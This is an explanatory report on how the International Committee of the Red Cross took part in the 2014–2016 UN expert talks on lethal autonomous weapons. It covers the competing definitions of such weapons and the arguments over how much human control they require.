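# The International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

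## The ICRC, the weapons convention and the three expert meetings

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, governments held three informal meetings on such weapons in Geneva under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The ICRC took part and held two expert meetings of its own, in March 2014 and March 2016, to inform the talks. Participants disagreed about which weapons to discuss, how much control people must keep over them, and whether existing law is enough. The ICRC began with open questions on these issues, but by 2016 it was asking states to set limits.

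The ICRC, founded in 1863 and based in Geneva, is an association under the Swiss Civil Code. Its 15 to 25 members are all Swiss citizens and choose new members themselves. But states recognise it by name in the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, and it has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it protects and assists victims of armed conflict as a neutral intermediary. It also works to spread knowledge of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and "to prepare any development thereof". This last task explains why the ICRC, a humanitarian organisation, takes its own legal positions at weapons talks.

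States have reason to listen to the ICRC, which says it played an important part in developing the CCW and its protocols (ICRC, 2025). In the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the treaty's members also recognised its "crucial role" and encouraged it to lend its expertise to future meetings.

The ICRC has no vote, however. The CCW's *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), which cover meetings on the treaty's mines protocol, admit the ICRC as an observer so that states can draw on its "relevant expertise". The CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain the same wording. Non-governmental organisations have fewer rights. They may attend public meetings and submit papers, but may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves.

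The ICRC has no vote in the CCW, but its lack of a veto matters more in practice, because members decide by consensus and any one of them can stop a decision by objecting. The ICRC can only persuade, and even its right to speak depends on the states' goodwill. In November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the ICRC, and argued that they should speak only in informal mode, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* (Varella and Acheson, 2023).

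### How the convention works

States began negotiating the CCW because Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contained no rules on particular weapons. They adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and by December 2016 it had 123 members. The treaty is a short framework, and its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols attached to it. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any member may propose another, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol, without a new institution.

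The CCW's consensus rule is an obstacle to agreement. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of formal objection. This is weaker than unanimity, since a state can let a text through while putting its reservations on record. According to the paper, the rule has encouraged militarily significant states to take part in the CCW but has also made substantive progress difficult. Frustration with it helped push supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to negotiate those treaties elsewhere. Bringing autonomous weapons to the CCW meant accepting that the states most likely to build them would take part and that any of those states could block the outcome.

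Protocol IV is the best example of what the treaty can achieve. In 1995 members prohibited the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used them in war, and in 2016 they noted that there had still been no confirmed use. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) attributes the ban to concerns that such lasers would cause unnecessary suffering and that they offended against humanity and the public conscience. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still presenting the laser ban as the model for autonomous weapons.

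The laser ban is only a partial precedent. After its first expert meeting, the ICRC (2014) reported that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use, for instance to shoot down incoming rockets. The laser ban was preventive, but a ban on everything that meets the ICRC's definition would have removed equipment that armed forces relied on. The precedent fits better if the ban covers only a narrower group of weapons that nobody has yet fielded, so applying it depends on the disputed question of how to define the weapons.

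### The 2013 mandate and its result

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in the first half of 2013. About six months later, at the annual meeting of CCW members, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France proposed an informal meeting of experts, and the members agreed to it on 15 November. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, followed the drafting of the mandate for Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

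The experts were to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". India secured an addition tying the discussion to the objectives and purposes of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" beside "emerging", also without success. States that preferred to keep weapons already in service out of the talks could cite the surviving text. At the same meeting, the ICRC pointed out that it was unclear whether autonomous weapons could ever be used lawfully, given how little human control they involve.

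The mandate was limited to discussion and did not authorise anyone to negotiate a text. The chair would report back to the members. Under the wording for the second meeting, reproduced by Reaching Critical Will, the chair would do so "under his or her own responsibility". Such a report does not commit any government to its contents.

The first meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW 2014 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons*). *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of the ICRC's own second expert meeting, misdates it to April 2014. UN Geneva (2014) announced record attendance and described ethical, legal, military and technical debates. That November, in its statement to the *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), the ICRC urged governments to extend the mandate into 2015. They did, and met again from 13 to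 17 April 2015. The third meeting followed from 11 to 15 April 2016, with a chair's summary as its agreed outcome, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015).

At the treaty's five-yearly review conference in December 2016, members welcomed the informal discussions, took note of the chairs' reports, and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all of them, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. This gave them a better forum, but three years of talks had not produced a rule. The Group also started slowly. Members had planned ten days of work in 2017, with a session in April, or in August if the money did not arrive in time. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists only one session that year, five days in November. The Group was still at work nearly a decade later. On 4 September 2026, according to a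 United Nations (2026) transcript, it adopted a report by consensus that set out possible elements of an instrument but left open what kind of instrument that would be.

### The rules everyone argued from

All sides drew on the same few rules of humanitarian law. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. A gunner may fire on a tank but not on the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a commander may not destroy a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out a strike to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as hitting an arms factory at night, when the workers have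 gone home.

Each of these requires a judgement about a particular place and moment, which makes them hard to hand over to a machine.

Legal review takes place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a defence ministry that wants a munition that searches for radar signals should first find out whether the munition can tell an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport. The obligation binds states that have joined the protocol, and each state carries out its own reviews.

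The Martens Clause, as worded in the CCW's preamble, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Before 1995, for instance, no treaty named blinding lasers, but their opponents could still object that the public conscience would not accept them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. The clause gave the ICRC a way to make an ethical argument within a legal one. Even if a weapon passed every test of distinction and proportionality, people might still find it intolerable that a machine had made the choice.

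### The ICRC's own meetings

The ICRC first raised autonomous weapons in a 2011 report for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Besides its remarks in the CCW sessions, its main contributions up to August 2016 were these:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 2011 | *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* |
| 26–28 March 2014 | Expert meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems: technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects* |
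| 9 May 2014 | *Report of the ICRC Expert Meeting* on the March meeting (summary) |
| By November 2014 | *Autonomous weapon systems: technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects* (full report) |
| November 2014 | Statement, *Meeting of States Parties* to the CCW |
| 15–16 March 2016 | Expert meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (on increasing autonomy in the critical functions) |
| 11 April 2016 | *Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems* |
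| August 2016 | *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (report of the 2016 meeting) |

The March 2014 meeting, in Geneva, brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The ICRC sent participants a background document beforehand. The sessions covered civilian robotics first, then military uses and weapons already in service, and finally law, accountability and ethics. The second meeting, at Versoix outside Geneva, was shorter and narrower. Twenty states and 14 experts spent six sessions over two days concentrating on autonomy in what the ICRC calls a weapon's critical functions, selecting and attacking targets.

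The two meetings were small compared with the treaty's membership of more than a hundred states, but the participants were well chosen. Sixteen governments attended both, including China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which gave the discussions some continuity. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state missing.

The ICRC published its 2014 summary on 9 May, four days before the first CCW meeting opened, and the summary appears among that meeting's documents. The Versoix report came out in August 2016, four months after the last informal meeting closed. Delegates at that April meeting had the ICRC's own position paper, dated the day the meeting opened, but not the published account of the expert discussion behind it. The full report was available in time only for the review conference in December.

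Both meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials can therefore speak more freely and test an argument without committing their government to it. The rule also makes the reports harder to interpret, because "one participant" may be an American officer or a campaigner's lawyer, and a view that "some participants" held may belong to two people or ten. The summaries are good evidence that an argument was made, but they give little indication of how many states held it. Establishing a government's position requires its own statements or published policy. At the time of the 2014 meeting, the ICRC knew of only two public national policies on these weapons, the American and the British.

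The ICRC wrote both summaries under its sole responsibility. It warned in 2014 that the points it highlighted "do not necessarily reflect a convergence of views", and that any agreement it noted gave only a sense of the opinions of those who spoke. Some sentences in the 2014 highlights are harder to interpret because they are not attributed to anyone. For example, the claim that software capable of the judgements IHL requires is "unlikely to be possible in the foreseeable future" is presented as fact. It could be an expert's forecast, a general impression among participants or the ICRC's own opinion.

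The Versoix report provides a partial check. Besides the summary and the ICRC's background paper, it contains 13 papers by named speakers, each responsible for their own paper. Colonel Zhang Xinli, for example, writes on legal issues, and Richard Moyes on meaningful human control over individual attacks. The papers show who argued what, but they do not represent government positions, and some include material the speakers did not present at the meeting. They cover only selected presentations and none of the discussion from the floor, where government officials spoke.

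By then the ICRC was also an interested party, since it had called for limits while writing up a debate about them. The ICRC included objections to its own approach in its summary, which is somewhat reassuring. Several participants thought its definition of an autonomous weapon was too broad because it covered weapons that states already considered lawful.

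## Which weapons the talks should cover

The ICRC's first definition of an autonomous weapon was much narrower than the one participants objected to at Versoix. In 2011 it distinguished automated weapons, which detect a particular type of target and then fire or detonate by themselves, from autonomous weapons, which "can learn or adapt" as circumstances change. A truly autonomous weapon would have needed artificial intelligence capable of applying IHL, and no such weapon existed. The background paper for the ICRC's March 2014 meeting no longer used this distinction to set the scope. Both kinds of weapon could select and attack targets within the limits of their programming, and they seemed to differ only in their degree of freedom.

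The March 2014 definition covered weapons that can independently select and attack targets, and it named four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. In its statement to the CCW meeting of April 2015, the ICRC replaced "independently" with "without human intervention". It also made acquiring and tracking part of "select", along with searching, detecting and identifying. "Attack" meant to intercept, use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy. The April 2016 wording, in the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), is nearly identical but omits "intercept".

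These changes mostly tidied the language, but they also removed an ambiguity. With four functions on the list, it was unclear how to class a gun that acquires and tracks people by itself but waits for a soldier to approve the shot. The 2014 background paper also suggested that a remote-controlled weapon would become semi-autonomous or autonomous if it could select "and/or" attack targets independently. Under the later wording, a weapon must do both to meet the definition. That excludes the border sentry guns that, as far as the ICRC could tell in 2016, found human targets themselves but needed an operator's permission to fire. The definition never covered drones whose operators choose and fire at targets by remote control.

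The ICRC focused on functions because whole machines are hard to rank by autonomy. An armed drone in 2014 might take off, navigate and land by itself while a person still chose what it fired at, so rating its overall autonomy would be little help in judging whether it was lawful. IHL regulates the choice of target and the use of force against it, so the ICRC told the 2015 meeting that selecting and attacking targets were the functions most relevant to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

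The ICRC included weapons already in service because they were the best available evidence. Armed forces had already decided where and against what they would let these weapons fire, and those decisions might show which limits work. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the first CCW meeting, called the scope "deliberately broad" and suggested that states share their legal reviews of such weapons. In 2015 the ICRC added that focusing only on distant, hypothetical scenarios would lead states to neglect weapons that already existed or were close to deployment.

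This is a good argument for studying existing weapons, but they are a skewed sample. Most were in service because they suited narrow tasks in simple surroundings. Studying them can show that tight limits are workable, but it shows much less about how far a government could safely loosen those limits.

### What the March 2014 meeting heard

The first speaker at the ICRC's 2014 meeting described robots that did best at a single simple task in a predictable place. They perceived little of their surroundings, adapted badly to surprises and usually could not find another way to do the job after a failure. Giving them more freedom made their behaviour harder to predict. A speaker on military robotics called existing autonomous systems "brittle" and noted that nobody had a standard method for testing them. This speaker thought poor perception was perhaps the greatest barrier to autonomous weapons.

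Armed forces were still interested because they hoped to need fewer people, expose their own troops to less danger, and use one machine for everything from identifying a target to attacking it. Autonomy would also make them less dependent on radio links, which an enemy can jam. But one participant at the meeting pointed out that many of these benefits were available with a person still selecting and attacking targets by remote control, and a speaker expected high purchase and maintenance costs to cancel the savings on staff.

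According to the ICRC's summary, the weapons already in use were tightly constrained. They defended against rockets or attacked specific military installations such as radars, mostly at sea or away from populated areas. Their targets were mainly vehicles and objects, but two speakers pointed to sentry weapons with autonomous modes for use against people.

The speaker on military robotics said that developers could already build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, provided they or the users accepted a high failure and accident rate. Yet speakers and participants also agreed that "fully autonomous weapon systems" were inconceivable with the technology of the day. The two statements are compatible because the speaker meant a machine that finds and attacks targets by itself, however badly, while the others meant a sophisticated machine that determines its own actions,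 makes complex decisions and adapts to its environment. Much of the argument over scope came from these two meanings of "autonomy".

The technical judgements date from 2014, and the one about perception was soon outdated. Participants at the meeting heard that visual recognition was still unreliable. By April 2015, a leading AI researcher had told CCW delegates that computers could recognise more than 1,000 categories of objects and outperform people at recognising faces. This account comes from the *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

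By 2026, some weapons could operate fully autonomously, but armed forces fielded them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in the legal journal Just Security. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, writes that the technology is becoming more advanced and widespread. This supports the ICRC's decision to include existing weapons, since a defence ministry can change a policy much faster than engineers can develop a new machine.

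### The case for a narrower definition

British officials brought a very different definition to the March 2014 meeting, taken from their defence ministry's 2011 doctrine. Under it, an automated system follows predefined rules with predictable outcomes, while an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action. The autonomous system's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. At Versoix in 2016, Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the ministry gave Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, as an example of an automated system. He thought it extremely unlikely that any technology would ever meet the definition of an autonomous system.

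A serious argument for some kind of narrow definition is that a treaty built on the ICRC's definition would have needed a long list of exceptions for weapons already in service, such as the missile- and rocket-defence weapons of at least 30 states. One participant at Versoix said states would need a narrower definition to agree on regulation. Another argued that autonomy in particular functions did not necessarily make the whole weapon autonomous. Stroud-Turp feared that pre-emptive rules would hamper research on precision, defensive systems and even civilian technology.

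Supporters of a narrow scope could also appeal to the CCW mandate, which referred to emerging technologies. In the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), Michael Meier said that the talks concerned "future weapons", not remotely piloted aircraft or other existing systems. A participant at Versoix would have excluded missile defences as not "lethal", because they fire at objects. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian research institute PIR Center, inferred from a Russian military encyclopaedia that his country's armed forces would reserve the term "autonomous" for intelligent robots that existed only as laboratory models.

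The British test suits this argument poorly because it depends on how intelligent the machine is. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, objects that the definition seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence and therefore misses the weapons actually in development. CNAS (2015) made a similar point to the CCW meeting, saying that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent", just as the computer Deep Blue played chess on its own without being self-aware. The British definition would exclude a munition that searched a city for anything shaped like an armoured vehicle, because the munition would not understand anyone's intent. Britain's statement that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons therefore committed it to very little, though its separate promise to keep the operation of weapons under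 human control committed it to more.

The technical basis for separating automated from autonomous weapons was also weak. In March 2014 one speaker distinguished machines that follow fixed rules from those that reason with probabilities, but expected future military systems to combine both methods. At Versoix all three speakers in the opening session agreed that no clear line separated automated from autonomous weapons.

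The ICRC told the Versoix meeting that it was using its definition to examine the full range of relevant weapons, including those that raised no legal difficulty, and not "to establish a prohibition" or to develop new rules. It grouped these weapons together because they all raised the same questions: whether they could be used in compliance with IHL in the intended circumstances, whether anyone could be held responsible if they were not, and whether it was ethically acceptable for them to select and attack targets by themselves.

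That reply justifies a broad definition for study, but it leaves for later the question of which weapons to regulate. The ICRC was already asking for limits, and setting them would require a further distinction among the weapons in its broad class. Its critics had a point, although states could study a broad range of weapons and still agree on a treaty covering fewer of them. The deeper disagreement was over how to draw the narrower category. Britain based it on the machine's sophistication, whereas the ICRC expected to consider tasks, targets and surroundings as well as the technology.

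### The American classes and three examples

American policy falls between these positions. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without "further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a sub-type that operators can stop before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected.

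These classes determine how much approval a weapon needs. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons for lethal attack and defence. It also allows supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against vehicles and objects such as missiles, but these weapons may not select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons may use some non-lethal force, such as electronic jamming of equipment. A new autonomous weapon for lethal attack would need additional review and approval before development and again before fielding.

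The table applies the three definitions to weapons that can all find a target with their own sensors.

| Weapon | ICRC (2016) | United States (2012) | United Kingdom (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radars and attacks them | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated |
| Ship's missile-defence gun such as Phalanx | Autonomous | Human-supervised autonomous | Automated |
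| Homing munition that looks for tanks after its launch towards a target area | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Automated |

Britain itself classified Phalanx. The other two British entries follow from the same test, since both munitions compare sensor data with stored target signatures and neither understands intent.

The loitering and homing munitions both choose a particular object after launch, but the American directive classifies them differently because of how it uses the word "select". It treats the homing munition's operator as having selected the target, provided that tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the munition's sensor will find only the intended targets when it switches on. Whether the homing munition counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how soldiers use it. If they fired it into an area they knew little about, it would be much harder to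 call it semi-autonomous. The classification matters because a new loitering munition for lethal attack needs the additional approval, while a homing munition does not. The ICRC considers both autonomous, with the loitering munition having more freedom in time and space.

American policy permits Phalanx for local defence because an operator can stop it, and an unsupervised version would lose that permission. The ICRC says supervision may help make such a gun acceptable, but still includes the gun in the discussion. The British definition puts all three weapons outside the autonomous class, so they are subject only to ordinary legal review and Britain's general promise of human control.

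The US classification is close to the ICRC's in breadth, since it covers weapons already in service. Yet the United States wanted to keep existing weapons out of the CCW talks. These positions are compatible because a department can waive or rewrite its own approval procedure but would have much less freedom to change a treaty.

The United States has since revised the procedure more than the definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the new version added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on development. The 2012 definition referred to intervention by "a human operator"; the new one, as quoted in Hammerton's *LAWS Need Laws* (2025), has "by an operator", which probably makes little difference.

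On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that there is still no internationally agreed definition.

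### What scholars made of the critical functions

Chris Jenks, an American law professor, accepted the ICRC's focus but used it to criticise the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban. In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016), he argued that visions of future killer robots obscured the real concern, which was a weapon's ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. But states had used weapons with that ability since 1980, and the campaign had been unable to say which of them it wanted to prohibit. Jenks proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people. This would exempt most missile defences without requiring anyone to decide whether a machine understands intent, so it answers the Versoix objection better than the British definition does. The moratorium would not cover a weapon that attacks vehicles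 and kills the people inside them.

The vocabulary of critical functions spread well beyond the ICRC. Bode and Huelss adopted it in a book on how autonomous weapons change norms on the use of force, and counted prioritising targets as one of the functions. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, Jenks and Rain Liivoja listed the United States, Britain, Pakistan and Human Rights Watch among those who spoke of weapons that "select and engage" targets. Participants still disagreed about what made a weapon autonomous, so the shared phrase did not settle which weapons the talks should cover.

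Jenks and Liivoja also pointed out that this focus leaves out navigation. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and in their view that includes the movements of a driverless supply truck. If such trucks became safer than remotely driven ones, the law might even require armed forces that owned them to use them. Jenks and Liivoja still thought navigation did not belong in a treaty about weapons. But a speaker at Versoix had described a case where the two are hard to separate. A ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom to choose its route could cause civilian damage by driving through a village on the way.

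Software has since created a larger difficulty. CSIS argues that the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The ICRC's wording can cover such a chain if it runs from detection to attack without human intervention, but not if the software chooses the targets and passes them to a person for approval, even if that person has only a few seconds to decide.

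## How much human control is needed, and when

Whichever weapons a treaty covered, states would still have to decide what people must do to keep control of them. No delegation at the April 2015 meeting argued for weapons that operate without human control, according to *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) by the British campaign group Article 36. The harder question was when people need to exercise control. In its paper of 11 April 2016, the ICRC asked whether control over a weapon's development and activation could make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. In a statement to delegates the same day, it said that this "remains unclear".

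People can exercise control over a weapon at three stages of its life. During development, engineers design, program and test the weapon, lawyers review it, and the armed forces can write limits into the instructions for its use. At deployment, a commander decides to use it for a particular purpose in a particular place, which requires knowing how it works and whether civilians are nearby. During operation, the weapon finds and attacks targets. For the MU90, an anti-submarine torpedo discussed at Versoix, people program a minimum operating depth and a crew launches it. The torpedo then uses its own sensors to find and attack the submarine, so all the human control comes before the operation stage.

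### The eight factors and the five elements

The ICRC thought the human control needed would vary from weapon to weapon. Its April paper listed eight factors that affect whether a force can use an autonomous weapon lawfully: the task, the type of target, the environment, the weapon's movement, the duration of its operation, its adaptability, its reliability, and whether people can supervise it and switch it off. The ICRC wrote that a stationary weapon with one task and few kinds of target, working briefly in uncluttered surroundings, might be predictable enough for its operator to answer for the results, but that the conclusion "may be very different" for a mobile weapon with several tasks among many kinds of object.

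The table applies this contrast to all eight factors. The ICRC's comparison left out reliability and supervision, so those rows draw on the Versoix discussions.

| Factor | Rocket-defence gun at a military base | Mobile weapon searching a wide area |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Intercepting projectiles | Several tasks, possibly changing |
| Target | Rockets, shells and mortar rounds | Radars, vehicles, perhaps people |
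| Environment | Airspace with known civilian flight paths | Places where civilians come and go |
| Movement | None | Wide, so the user cannot know where it will strike |
| Duration | Limited periods | Long enough for the user's information to go out of date |
| Adaptability | Fixed function | May change its behaviour in response to events |
| Reliability | Years of use in one role | Testers cannot reproduce every situation |
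| Supervision | An operator can shut it off | Distance or jamming may cut the link |

The factors also affect one another. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist who spoke at Versoix, gave the example of software that finds the cat in 99% of pictures containing one but also reports a cat in 2% of pictures without one. A weapon that recognised tanks equally well would most likely pick out only tanks among ten tanks and ten civilian trucks in a desert. On roads with ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about ten tanks and 20 civilian vehicles with the same error rates, so about two-thirds of its targets would be unlawful.

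The April paper's list omits the type of force and munition, which the ICRC's background paper for Versoix had included. The omission is hard to explain, because a small directed charge and a large explosive warhead do very different damage when a weapon picks the wrong target. Another speaker at Versoix added the amount of ammunition and the number of weapons deployed. Without such items, the April list is better suited to estimating the chance of an error than the damage it would do.

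The ICRC also set out five elements that others had suggested for judging human control:

- **Predictability:** people can foresee what the weapon will do in the circumstances of its use.
- **Reliability:** it works as intended and rarely fails.
- **Human intervention:** people can act on it during development, deployment and use.
- **Knowledge:** they have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings.
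- **Accountability:** someone answers for what it does.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A sea mine that fires every time it detects a matching hull is reliable, but the people who laid it may not know when it will fire or at which vessel. In 2016 the ICRC asked how much of each a weapon needs but gave no figure.

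### What speakers reported about particular weapons

Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described C-RAM, a land-based system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates "engagement zones" within which it will fire once activated. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. A commander decides when to switch the system on, oversees it and can shut it off at any time. Participants heard that there had been no reported collateral-damage incidents in 11 years, and Hall wrote that C-RAM had protected people and property in hundreds of attacks since 2005. This is a good record, but the armed forces that use the weapon reported it. Hall warned against generalising from it, because a function that matters for C-RAM may not matter for a weapon with another purpose.

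Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job with interceptor missiles. The Indian analyst Ajey Lele put its success rate at about 90% and wrote that such systems can tell friendly aircraft from threats. But according to the ICRC's summary of the session, Iron Dome had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. A later speaker cited the American Patriot missile-defence system, which had apparently hit its own side in two of 13 engagements during one period. These errors were reported in missile defence, the kind of use that the ICRC's factors favour, so a narrow task does not guarantee safety.

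Trophy, another Israeli system, protects armoured vehicles. Its radar tracks an incoming munition, and if the computer calculates that the munition will hit, the system fires small metal balls to stop it. Trophy normally stays on for a whole journey but fires only at an incoming threat. The speaker, listed in the programme as Gabi Siboni of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, knew of no reported civilian casualties in five years of operational use. One participant asked what would happen if Trophy were on an unmanned vehicle that lost contact with its operator. Siboni replied that nobody should use the system with unreliable communications, and that an operator who let it continue would be accountable.

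He also described Sentry Tech, a gun system that detects and identifies people and alerts an operator, who then fires it from a distant station. Asked whether it could fire by itself, he said its users fired it only by remote control. The ICRC noted that a software upgrade might be enough to remove the operator from the decision to fire guns like this.

The American CAPTOR mine, no longer in service by 2016, had no such operator. It was tethered to the seabed, compared sounds with stored submarine signatures, and launched a torpedo when it found a match. Once a navy had laid it, nobody could communicate with it. The speaker on naval weapons said that some mines shut down after a set number of weeks while others stay active as long as the battery lasts, and that states tell one another where they have laid them. He was confident that acoustic signatures would protect civilian ships. One participant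 suggested that autonomy might be easier to develop at sea, where there is less clutter than on land. Another replied that the sea contains more and more civilian objects, including scientific and industrial vehicles. A fixed position limits where such a mine can strike, but its user's knowledge of the surroundings becomes more outdated the longer the mine stays active.

Heather Roff of Oxford University compared two loitering munitions. The German TARES, designed to attack equipment, had a range of 200 km, a flight time of four hours and a 20 kg warhead. Hero 30, designed to attack people, had a range of 40 km, a flight time of 30 minutes and a 0.5 kg warhead. According to Roff, a person still chose the targets of both, but weapons like these could become autonomous. The ICRC's background paper, however, described TARES, then in development, as already selecting and attacking targets with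 its own sensors. It is not obvious which would need closer control if both were autonomous, because Hero 30 would search a smaller area for less time and carry a much smaller warhead, but could attack the wrong person.

### Three views of sufficient control

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, gave the best defence of relying on decisions made before the weapon operates. She followed NATO's targeting process through its six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and legally check targets, analysts compare the available weapons and match them to targets, a unit plans and carries out the attack, and others assess the result. The radar-seeking Harpy acts without people only during the attack itself, after people have chosen the area, the time limits and the kind of target. Like any use of force, a Harpy attack reaches a moment after which nobody can influence its direct effects. On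 this view, those who ask for a person at the last moment overlook most of the control that armed forces exercise.

Ekelhof's defence works best when the planners know what they are sending the weapon to hit. She accepted that weapons which adapt, or draw up their own target lists, might give machines too much control over the process. Roff described a problem that could arise sooner. She surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms exporters and found none that could set its own goals, but she expected armed forces to combine existing semi-autonomous weapons into groups. A commander would then choose the battlespace without knowing which targets in it the group would destroy, even though no single weapon was autonomous.

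Richard Moyes of Article 36 wanted human control over every individual attack. His argument applies even to accurate machines, because IHL places its duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the objective, weigh the expected harm and call the attack off if circumstances change. A machine that matches heat patterns to armoured vehicles performs a calculation its commander has anticipated, but only the commander applies the law. On this view, a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

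Moyes accepted that one approval could cover several shots, because an attack can include several uses of force if it is limited in space and time. If a group of enemy vehicles is in a single area the commander knows, one decision can reasonably cover them all. As the area grows and the commander knows less about it, the decision stops being a judgement about a specific objective. He feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covered a whole campaign. Article 36 had told the 2015 meeting that users lose control when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader target indicators, or among more objects that match them.

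The weak point is the boundary, and Moyes conceded that existing law does not settle where it lies. Participants at Versoix could not settle it either. One asked whether the legal assessment applies to the activation of the machine or to each attack that follows. A speaker replied that every use of force must comply with the law, but that people assess pre-planned attacks at the planning stage. The ICRC added in a note that it remained unclear whether activation counts as an attack. If it does, the commander must finish the proportionality assessment before the weapon has found a target.

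Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College, speaking in a personal capacity, argued that the test was whether a person could reasonably predict that the weapon would comply with IHL. He held that if a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine attacks exactly that, the person has selected the target, however long before the attack. In his view, the law forbids handing over a combination of functions that amounts to the decision to kill. He chose a standard of reasonableness because a lower one would let people blame computers for violations, and a higher one would be unworkable given complex software and the confusion of battle.

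This test has the advantage of applying to all weapons without requiring a line between automated and autonomous ones, but it is difficult to carry out. When a participant asked how anyone could realistically assess predictability, a speaker cited the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. He said it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle that, although a machine could wait longer before firing. On Schuller's terms, this uncertainty counts against the weapon, because a weapon is "potentially unlawful" if nobody can reasonably predict its compliance.

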